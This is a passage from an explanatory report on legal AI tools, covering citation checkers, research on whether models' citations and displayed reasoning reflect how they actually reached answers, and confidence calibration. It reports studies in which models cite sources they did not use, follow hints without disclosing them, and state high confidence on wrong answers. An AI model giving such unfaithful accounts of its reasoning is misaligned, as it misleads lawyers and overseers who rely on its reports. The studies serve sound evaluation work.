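- The false positive rate for citations with pinpoints is the same as for all the good citations in the study, including those without one.

Verma's figures for briefs are more encouraging. At those rates, Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt would catch 1.5 of the two errors and raise 2.7 false alarms, and 1.3% of the passed citations would be wrong. But those figures come from far fewer citations with pinpoints. Measured recall may also be a little too low throughout, because some altered citations may still support the sentence by chance. Verma's analysts agreed with the expected labels 84% to 88% of the time.

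Under *Park* and *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who signs the brief has to read all the cited cases anyway. A false alarm adds little more than a second look, so a checker with high recall is useful to her even if it raises many false alarms. But she may read a case less carefully if the checker has passed its citation. A judge's clerk with several briefs to screen may prefer fewer false alarms.

### Why another test found 97% accuracy

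*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports much better results. Its benchmark, PARCEL, tests whether software can tell if a decision supports a short description of it. The descriptions are like those lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

The researchers had a language model write accurate descriptions of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court, then produce false versions. Some false versions contradicted the decision, for instance by reversing the outcome, and others added something that wasn't in it, such as a precedent the court never cited. Seven models, given the full opinion, then classified each of the resulting 3,396 claims as supported, refuted or not found. Their accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%.

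PARCEL's question is easier than Verma's in one respect, because a model that sees the whole opinion only has to decide whether the case supports the claim anywhere. A correct statement with a wrong page number would count as supported in PARCEL but as an error in Verma's test. For a lawyer, a wrong page is usually a smaller mistake than a wrong holding, so PARCEL comes closer to testing for the error that matters most.

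But its claims are synthetic, while Verma kept the sentences that judges and lawyers had written and altered only the citations. A model asked to write a false claim may make a more obvious error than a lawyer who overstates a holding. Gemini 3 Flash, the model with 97% accuracy, also appears to have written the claims, which might have given it an advantage. GPT-5's 83.2% recall on misrepresented content in LePhantomCite is perhaps more realistic, since GPT-5 had to find the opinion first, although the false alarm rate was also much higher there.

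The models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. This is a worrying weakness in a citation checker, because it is easy to mistakenly cite a case that is on the right subject but doesn't address the point.

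Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, and the benchmark counts the claim as not found because those words don't appear. According to Demir and Canbaz, models that accepted the claim relied on general legal knowledge instead of the text. A lawyer who looked up the statute might also accept it.

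Models also had some difficulty distinguishing the majority opinion from the dissent. When a claim attributed one's position to the other, they were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 96% when a claim reversed the outcome.

Only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models. However, a simple majority vote would do worse than the best model. It would get 158 claims (4.7%) wrong, because at least four of the seven models misjudged each of them, while Gemini 3 Flash alone got about 3% wrong.

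### A record of every claim

Most checkers examine a finished document, but *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that checks each claim as part of producing an answer. One component drafts the answer from eight retrieved passages. A separate component receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft. It splits the explanation into individual claims and compares each with the passage it cites. It then labels each claim supported, partial, unsupported or miscited, with a short reason.

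In one example, a user asks whether a marketing agreement covers ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer says it doesn't and cites clause 9, but that clause is about sharing revenue, so the audit record labels the claim unsupported. The user still gets the answer, with the record attached, and can see which sentence to check.

This is more useful than a single score for the whole answer. To test the system, the researchers had two people with legal training label 148 claims without seeing its labels. The two agreed on 131 claims, which the researchers used as the standard. In deciding whether a claim needed attention, the system had a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.84. But its four labels matched the human ones less than half the time, so Qian and colleagues call them advisory.

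A "supported" label was weaker evidence than the F1 score suggests. The published precision and recall imply that the people found 11 of the 35 claims labelled "supported", or about 31%, to be at least partly unsupported. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different. Recall may also be lower in ordinary use, because the sample had equal numbers of each label. If the software labels most claims in a normal answer "supported", the errors it misses among them will make up a larger share of all errors.

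Qian and colleagues list other limits. The people who labeled the claims were collaborators on the project. They labeled claims that the system had extracted, so the test couldn't reveal any it had left out, and they didn't assess the written reasons. The drafting and checking components also use the same underlying model, which may be biased toward its own output.

The record doesn't make the answers more accurate either. The system delivers a draft once it passes a format check, whatever the audit finds, and rewriting didn't improve any draft in the main test. The researchers tested the system on material supplied with each question, and they describe it as a way of keeping citations disciplined, not as open legal research. A lawyer can't tell from the record whether a controlling case is missing.

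### Commercial citation checkers

Lawyers can already buy many citation checkers, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of one. *Fighting Hallucinations*, a column by Black for the ABA Journal, describes seven but gives no error rates. CiteSentinel concentrates on whether the cited cases are valid, while others, such as BriefCatch's RealityCheck, also assess quotations and holdings. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener, so it may have the same gaps as those databases. The LePhantomCite results support Black's advice that lawyers ask which case law database a tool relies on.

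BriefCatch (2026) describes RealityCheck as a database lookup followed by AI models that judge whether quotations are accurate and whether the cited sources support the claims. The company ran it on the brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, for which the Fifth Circuit had sanctioned a lawyer, and says it found every error the court listed and seven more. That is encouraging, but the company tested only one brief, which it chose itself, and the announcement doesn't include how many correct citations the tool flagged by mistake.

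LitigatorsAi adds more layers of checking, according to the vendor's own announcement, *LitigatorsAi Launches Court Safe Citation Validation to Catch Ai-Fabricated Case Law* (BCC Research, 2026). Fixed rules check the format, then a panel of AI reviewers judges whether each citation is real and correctly used. Disagreement leads to a further review, and a person has to approve every citation, including those that pass. This design is sensible if that person opens the cited case.

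Another legal technology company, Filevine, now has an AI citator. *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports a claim by Filevine's chief executive that it performs as well as or better than the leading citators. The claim is worth testing carefully, because a citator that relies on AI to read the later cases, rather than largely on human editors, could make the same kinds of mistake as the tool it is supposed to check.

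Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that more checkers are coming, including one from university researchers. Material for comparing them already exists. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use LePhantomCite to audit products before buying them, and *LegalCiteBench* (2026) includes tasks in which a model must find and correct wrong citations. The models in the published tests are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better, but the results so far are too uneven to assume so.

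Lawyers also need to run a checker after the last edit. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) describes a Maryland law firm whose briefs contained inaccurate quotations. The lawyers told the judge that they had researched the cases in Westlaw and then used a closed AI system to edit the briefs, and that the editing introduced the errors. If that is what happened, a check of the earlier draft would not have caught them.

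## Do citations and explanations show why the tool gave its answer?

Citations and explanations do not reliably show why the tool gave its answer. A source link can lead to an opinion that fully supports the answer even though the opinion had no effect on what the model wrote. Similarly, the reasoning that some tools display can support the answer without having influenced it. Researchers can test for both problems, but most of their methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which vendors rarely give customers. Few of the tests have used legal material.

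### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that the tool retrieved and that causally influenced the statement. The paper's main concern is post-rationalization, in which a model answers from what it absorbed in training and then cites a retrieved document that seems to agree.

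In the bankruptcy deadline example, suppose the search returns *Kontrick* and four other opinions. The model might write "not jurisdictional" based on the text of *Kontrick*, or it might write this from its training and cite *Kontrick* because the opinion mentions the same rules. The lawyer sees the same sentence and link either way, and she can't tell which happened by reading *Kontrick*.

The difference would matter if one of the other four opinions were newer and treated this deadline differently. A model that relied on the retrieved text might then change its answer, while one that relied on memory might give the old answer and still cite *Kontrick*.

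Links that software adds to a finished answer can't reflect how the model produced that answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested a more promising design, in which the model has the documents in its input and writes the citations itself.

### Moving a citation by planting a few words

The model was Command R+, which the AI company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. It answered everyday questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a document the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again.

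A stray phrase supports nothing, so it shouldn't attract a citation. But when the researchers added it to a relevant document that the model had previously ignored, the model cited that document 57% of the time. When they added it to a random document, the figure was 12%. (Both figures count only the new answers in which the phrase appeared again.)

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

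This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, including those in which the phrase didn't reappear. The earlier figure of 57% would still be at least 36% if Wallat and colleagues had done the same, so the counting method explains only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models, prompts and phrases.

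Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than that model, and one was slightly worse. The test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it gives no reason to expect a more accurate tool to cite more faithfully.

The tests show that matching words can determine which source a model cites, but neither study proves that the answers came from memory. The model might have learned from the Ledger article both times that he played the Joker, and attached the wrong citation the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

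### What happens inside a model when it cites

To find out how a model decides whether to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used a method called activation patching:

1. They asked the same question twice, for example about the capital of Uganda. One prompt included a document that gave the answer, and the other included an irrelevant document with a similar structure.
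2. They recorded the activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each word as the text passes through its layers.
3. They copied some of the activations from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to start a citation.

The measure, D, is the model's score for an opening bracket, which would start a citation like "[1]", minus its score for a period, which would end the sentence without one. The effect of copying a set of activations into the run with the irrelevant document is then:

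(D after copying − D with the irrelevant document) ÷ (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

A result of 0 means that copying changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite.

Whether the model gave a citation depended heavily on matching names. Early on, the model marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that also appeared in the document. Later layers passed this signal on, and many components contributed to the final decision. Some of these were attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Corrupting the output of one head, labeled L15H8, removed over 60% of the citation behavior. But no single head could produce a citation alone, and restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the effect.

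The activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the most decisive, though they should have been if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose its citations in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This is an inference, because they didn't trace how the model produced the answer.

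The researchers also tried to repair faulty citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had identified. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying them by 0.6 removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones but made the answers slightly less accurate. Across the full set of questions, strengthening the components increased both correct and unwarranted citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The repairs mostly change how likely the model is to cite, and the researchers didn't test whether the new citations were faithful.

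The study tested one small model on simple factual questions, mostly with one short document at a time, and used no legal data. A commercial tool that uses a larger model and long opinions may work differently. If such a tool does match names, that would be a particular problem in law, because nearly every opinion in a search on bankruptcy deadlines will mention the same rules.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

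The method that uses the fewest resources is an entailment check, which needs only the finished text. Like the citation checkers discussed earlier, it uses a language model to judge whether the cited passage supports each claim.

Checking that a cited case supports an answer can't show that the model used the case. *Kontrick* supports "not jurisdictional" either way. To test this and other methods, researchers need claims whose origin they know. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) created such claims by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. If the model's new answer gave the changed fact, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory. A legal version of the test might change a filing deadline from 60 days to 90 in every retrieved document.

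Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory rather than the passages it was given. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. Readers of those models' answers could therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it had a citation.

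The exact rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model might read a passage and reject an implausible date, which the test would count as answering from memory. The largest model often gave the false date along with the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues set these answers aside, but a lawyer would probably want to see the warning.

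They then scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim based on the passages (a measure called AUROC). A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Entailment checks averaged 0.51.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good reason to expect entailment checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage. The cited passages therefore no longer agreed with the claims from memory. The checker should have caught the conflict and didn't, which suggests that it was also poor at checking support.

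### Removing passages

Another way to find out whether a model used a passage is to take it away. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and calculates how much less likely the original answer becomes:

effect of a passage = log(probability with all passages) − log(probability without that passage)

If removing *Kontrick* cut the probability of "not jurisdictional" from 90% to 30%, its effect would be 1.10. If the probability fell only to 88%, the effect would be 0.02. For each removal, the software computes how likely the original answer would have been, without having the model write a new one.

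This takes a separate calculation for every passage, or for every sentence if the researcher wants more detail. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number:

1. Divide the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences and compute the probability of the original statement. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a simple equation that predicts the probability from which sentences were present. The fitting method assumes that only a few sentences matter.
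4. Use each sentence's weight in the equation as its score.

In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences, but according to *Tokengeist* (2026), a typical ContextCite analysis runs the whole text through the model 64 times. Later methods try to reduce this computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use the model's attention patterns to predict the effect of removing text.

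When Westlaw's tool reversed the holding of *Robers*, an entailment check should have found that the opinion didn't support the answer, but it couldn't have shown how the mistake happened. Passage removal could have shown a lawyer or developer which sentences in the opinion led to it.

If removing a source barely changes the answer, the result is harder to interpret. When three retrieved opinions state the same rule, removing any one of them changes little, even if the model relied on all three. The effect is also small if the model could have given the answer from memory, whether or not it did. Both situations are common in legal research because courts repeat settled rules in many opinions, and those opinions are likely to be in the training data.

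These problems may explain the weak results that Abbas and colleagues report. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they ran it on. ContextCite is designed to measure how much each source contributes, which isn't quite the same as finding where a claim originated. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed date with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

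But even those methods mostly detected what the model could recall. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one model could produce without any passages, but when given altered passages, the model followed them in 191 of those cases. A warning based on this kind of score would therefore mostly flag answers that did come from the sources. In the main tests, fewer than half of the flags were right at any setting.

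*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate sources of the answer from passages already covered by the model's memory, using each passage's share of the total effect on the answer's probability. A passage counts as a source if its share is at least average. But at least one passage always meets that threshold, unless removing passages never lowers the probability, so the rule would credit a passage with the answer even if every effect were tiny.

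### Word-importance scores for predicted outcomes

Other research studies models that predict how a court will decide. These models output a label, such as "violation" or "no violation", instead of a written answer with citations. Word-importance methods score how much each word or passage in the facts contributed to the prediction, and software can then highlight the highest-scoring text as the model's rationale.

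Most of this work uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) trained models to select paragraphs as part of making a prediction. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) used a method called integrated gradients to score the words after the prediction, then compared the top-scoring paragraphs with those legal experts had marked.

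Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two newer techniques in both ways: against the model's own behavior and against lawyers' judgment. For the first, they measured two properties:

- **Sufficiency:** Does the model make the same prediction with nearly the same confidence when it gets only the highlighted text?
- **Comprehensiveness:** Does its confidence fall when the highlighted text is missing?

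Suppose a model predicts a violation with 90% confidence, and its confidence falls to 85% when given only the highlights and to 40% when given the text without them. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.95, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both scores are then adjusted by comparing them with the result for a blank text.

In the second test, a legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and highlighted the text that supported that outcome. Another expert then judged whether the first expert's highlights and those from each technique supported the outcome and were enough to reach it. The techniques scored well on faithfulness, but the model's "reasons" differed substantially from the experts'.

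The techniques may still have worked, by accurately exposing a model that predicts outcomes from patterns no lawyer would regard as reasons. Better agreement with lawyers would make the highlights more convincing, but not more faithful to the model. The sample was also small, with ten cases and one person judging the highlights. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) studied experts' word-level rationales and found that lawyers don't always agree with each other either.

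The patterns may come partly from bad data. Namazov and colleagues checked an older, widely used collection of these cases and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training examples labeled "no violation" were real findings of no violation. Most of the others were cases the Court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation. A model trained on such data could learn to recognize inadmissible cases, and a faithful explanation of its predictions would highlight text about admissibility.

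### Displayed reasoning

Some tools show the steps that supposedly led to the answer. A log of the searches a tool ran and the documents it opened can be accurate, because ordinary software can record those events. But the model writes the explanation of why those documents led to the conclusion, so that explanation needs testing.

To test whether a model's displayed reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer, researchers often put a hint at the answer in the question. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. Some keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But the displayed reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary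 models, although the study used only hints about the answer the user preferred, on multiple-choice exam questions.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) applied this kind of test to law in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They gave seven open models the facts of a case and asked whether a particular authority applied or whether a party had violated it. Then they asked again with the same facts but a different authority. For example, they first asked whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it had violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

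The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their explanations. This is a weak achievement, since the prompt told them to name one, and they usually just repeated it in the first sentence. Their conclusions changed much less consistently:

| Task | What the researchers changed | How often the conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases | The treaty article or legal category in the question | 30% to 77% |
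| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation in the question | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing the holding of a US case | The name of the cited precedent, replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

The last row is the least troubling, although it looks the worst. The researchers changed only the name of the precedent and left the surrounding text in place, so a careful lawyer might have picked the same holding.

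In the other rows, the same conclusion can be right for both authorities, because a state may have violated neither article. For confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the 12 cases per model in which the right answers differed. The conclusion should have changed in all of these cases, but it changed in only 50% to 67%. This is stronger evidence of a problem, but a model could also fail this test by trying to apply each obligation and getting one wrong, so the test can't fully separate unfaithful reasoning from bad reasoning.

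The models also changed their conclusions in 14% to 23% of the human rights cases when the researchers only reworded the question. So even a changed conclusion doesn't always mean the model applied the new authority.

Finally, the researchers tracked the models' internal signals to see when each conclusion became fixed. They found no case in which this happened before the model named the legal authority, so the test doesn't support the idea that the models decide first and add an authority afterward. However, the test was very unlikely to find such a case, because the prompt made the models name the authority at the start.

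### Do lawyers need faithful citations?

There is a good argument that citations and explanations don't need to show why the tool gave its answer. Courts judge a legal argument by the authorities it cites, not by how its author thought of it. Lawyers often start with a conclusion and look for a case to support it. In *Park v. Kim*, attorney Jae Lee did this, and the court faulted her for failing to read the case, not for looking for one. If a tool cites *Kontrick*, and the case supports the proposition, is still good law and binds the judge, the argument is equally strong whether the model relied on the text of *Kontrick* or on what it learned in training.

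A lawyer who can't tell whether an opinion supports a claim won't find out by learning that the model used it, because a model can rely on a source and misread it, as the *Robers* error showed. This weakens Wallat and colleagues' argument that faithfulness matters in fields such as law because complex documents make it hard to check whether a citation is correct.

The argument for faithfulness is stronger when the model's memory is outdated. On the gun question from the Stanford test, for example, a model trained before June 2024 could write from memory that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban and cite that court's opinion, which does say so, even if the search had also returned the Supreme Court's later reversal. A lawyer couldn't tell from the citation that the model had ignored newer law in its own search results. A citator would show the reversal, but it might not help if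 the newer authority were a statute or a decision that didn't mention the older case.

Faithfulness also matters for predicting how the tool will behave next time. Suppose a firm tests a tool on 40 ordinary confidentiality agreements, and the tool correctly reports that each one lasts two years, with a link to the right clause. If the tool took its answers from the clauses, the test is useful evidence that it will get the next agreement right. If it wrote "two years" because most such agreements say so, it may write the same thing about one that lasts seven. The ABA's ethics opinion lets lawyers check less when they have tested a tool on similar work, which makes sense only if the tool's past success came from reading the documents.

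A lawyer who reads every cited authority and searches for missing ones gains little from knowing whether the citations show why the tool gave its answer. Knowing this matters much more to a lawyer who wants to check less because of the tool's track record. It also matters more to a judge who relies on a tool, because the parties are entitled to the real reasons for the decision.

### What a law firm can test on a closed product

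Most legal AI tools are closed, so customers see only the output. Firms can't compute the probability of an answer or inspect the model's activations, so only the vendor can use several of the methods.

| Method | What it requires | Can a firm run it on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | The answer and the cited text | Yes, but it tests only support |
| Changing a fact in the source | Control over the documents | Yes, with documents the firm uploads |
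| Planting a phrase | Control over the documents | Yes, with uploaded documents |
| Changing the authority in the question | Control over the question | Yes |
| ContextCite and similar methods | The probability of the answer | No, though a firm can remove a document and ask again |
| Word-importance scores | Usually the model's internal calculations | Usually not |
| Activation patching | Full access to the model | No |

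Changing a fact in a source document is probably the most useful test for a firm. A lawyer could upload a copy of a contract, ask for the notice period, change it from 30 days to 45 and ask again in a new session. If the tool still answers 30 and links to the clause that now says 45, the link is misleading. If the tool can answer from uploaded documents alone, she could also use an altered copy of a well-known statute to test whether the model is answering from its memory of the law. She should label the copy clearly so that nobody relies on it later.

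Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the passages but not in their titles, which roughly doubled their estimate of how often models answered from memory. A lawyer running this test should therefore change the figure everywhere it appears, including headings and summaries. The new figure should be plausible, because a model may reject an absurd one. She should also ask the same question about the unaltered document several times, since some tools vary their answers.

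These tests work less well on a vendor's own library of cases, which the firm can't edit. A lawyer can instead ask about two rules that give different results on the same facts and see whether the answer changes. She can also look for a setting that excludes particular sources. If she excludes *Kontrick* and the tool gives the same answer, either another source was enough or the model relied on its training data, and she can't tell which from the output.

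## What does a confidence score say about a legal answer?

A lawyer can read a score of 90% as a probability only if someone has graded similar answers from the same tool and found that about nine in ten of those with that score were right. Language models tend to give scores that are too high on hard questions, and the few tests on legal questions suggest the same. A score can still help a lawyer decide what to check first if the tool's wrong answers usually score lower than its right ones.

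### What the number may measure

A score of "90%" can measure quite different things in different tools. The table lists five kinds of score, using as an example the question of whether a bankruptcy filing deadline is jurisdictional.

| Kind of score | How the software gets it | Why a wrong answer can score high |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Software combines those for "not jurisdictional". | The wording can be likely even if the law is wrong. |
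| Stated confidence | The prompt asks the model to write down how sure it is. | The model generates the number as text, just like the answer. |
| Agreement | The software asks the question ten times and counts how often the answer is the same. | A model can make the same mistake ten times. |
| Search similarity | The software measures how closely the retrieved passages match the question. | A close match can come from the wrong state or an overruled case. |
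| Separately trained checker | A second model, trained on examples with known answers, estimates the chance that the answer is right. | The question may be unlike the training examples. |

Token probabilities come most directly from the model, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Bench* that companies building on someone else's model often can't get them. These probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", C becomes a likely next token even if the reasoning was bad. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence for three models. The stated confidence was about as accurate as the token probabilities, and often slightly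 better, though the problem makes the comparison less reliable.

Stated confidence works with any model, but it is coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from models trained to reason at length.

The newest separately trained checkers are "decision models", which output a probability for each of several options and don't write text. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and trained it to give probabilities that match outcomes.

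### Scores in legal products

Paxton's confidence label of low, medium or high is still the clearest example. LawNext reported on the day the company introduced the label that the tool had averaged 93.82% accuracy on questions Stanford researchers had written to test for legal hallucinations. Paxton ran the test itself. More importantly, an average over all answers can't show whether those labeled "high" were right more often than those labeled "low". Because the labels don't stand for percentages, a lawyer can test whether answers with higher labels are right more often, but not whether the labels are calibrated.

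The two largest vendors emphasize signals other than confidence scores. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal features* promotes clearly explained reasoning and full citations. A LexisNexis article advises buyers to ask whether a platform signals when "confidence is lower or source grounding is weaker". That is good advice, but the article's description of the company's own Protégé mentions Shepard's validation and no confidence signal.

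### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Suppose a firm grades 100 answers from a tool that gives only two scores:

| Score | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

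ECE = (60/100 × |0.80 − 0.90|) + (40/100 × |0.60 − 0.60|) = 0.06

So the scores are off by six percentage points on average. Real tools give many different scores, so the tester has to group them into ranges, such as 80% to 90%, and the result depends partly on which ranges the tester chooses. ECE also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. To find out, Michael and colleagues subtract overall accuracy from average confidence, which here gives 78% − 72%, or six points of overconfidence.

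A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If a second tool marks every answer 80% and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0, so it is perfectly calibrated. But a lawyer with 100 of its answers knows only that about 20 are wrong, and the scores don't help her find them.

The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer marked 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and the expected score is lowest when each confidence score matches the true chance of being right, so overstating confidence makes it worse.

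The first tool's Brier score is 0.198 and the second tool's is 0.16, where lower is better. The second does better because more of its answers are right, although its confidence scores are useless for choosing which answers to check. It is fairer to compare the first tool with a version of itself that gives every answer a confidence score of 72%, its overall accuracy. That version's Brier score would be 0.202, so the tool's two confidence scores are only slightly better than one constant score. Readers therefore need to know a tool's accuracy to interpret the Brier score its vendor publishes.

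### Overconfidence on general tests

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

The gap depended on how hard the questions were. Most models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 59% accuracy. These puzzles require no knowledge of law. To study the effect of difficulty, the researchers had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from US government life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was 10%.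 When it only had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%.

The models' confidence fell on harder questions, but not enough. If legal tools behave the same way, their scores will be most inflated on difficult questions, where a lawyer most needs a warning. The reasoning models' confidence matched the true probabilities much better on this test, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

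ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, several of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions. The topics were spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Someone who guessed at random and marked every answer 25% would expect 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newest models at the time. A vendor that switches to a newer or cheaper model could therefore make its confidence scores worse without changing anything the lawyer sees.

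The confidence a model states may be inaccurate because the model doesn't use all the information it has. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a pattern in the activations of three small open models that predicted fairly well how often a model would answer a question correctly, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence. A separate, almost unrelated pattern correlated with the confidence the model stated. When the model answered the question and rated its confidence in the same response, the two patterns partly opposed each other.

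Miao and Ungar then adjusted the stated confidence to match the internal estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A vendor that runs its own model could do the same, but the method may not work as well for large models or legal questions.

### Confident mistakes about Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested the confidence scores that AI tools give their own legal answers. In early 2026, the researchers gave 60 short scenarios about Indian contract law to ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp. For each scenario, the tools had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

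| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| The same, as a share of all 60 | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

The study's main measure is the share of all 60 cases in which a tool was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10. This favors tools that make few mistakes, even if they give those mistakes high confidence scores. Among wrong answers alone, 57% of ChatGPT's, 64% of Perplexity's and 100% of Meta AI's had a confidence of 9 or 10. Any answer that Meta AI scored below 9 was right, so a user who double-checked only those answers would have found none of its 19 mistakes.

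In one scenario, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer hires someone else to complete the deal and sues for the cost. Indian law requires the buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity's answer gave a made-up period of seven days. Another scenario was about whether a 2018 amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it doesn't, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which reopened the question. Meta AI's answer presented it as settled, with a confidence of 10.

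The prompt probably made the tools more confident, because it told them to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court justice and to provide "a definitive verdict". The best answer on the 2018 amendment was that the law was unsettled, which doesn't fit that request. John and colleagues acknowledge this pressure and say that their results apply to this kind of prompt. They also note that their measure isn't a full test of calibration, because it leaves out the right answers given with the same high confidence.

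One suggested explanation is that the models favored older judgments over the amendment because there are so many more of them, but the evidence for this is thin. Each tool got between five and seven of the ten amendment questions right, only one fewer than it got right on the ten questions about damages and contract terms.

### Can a tool recognize when it should not answer?

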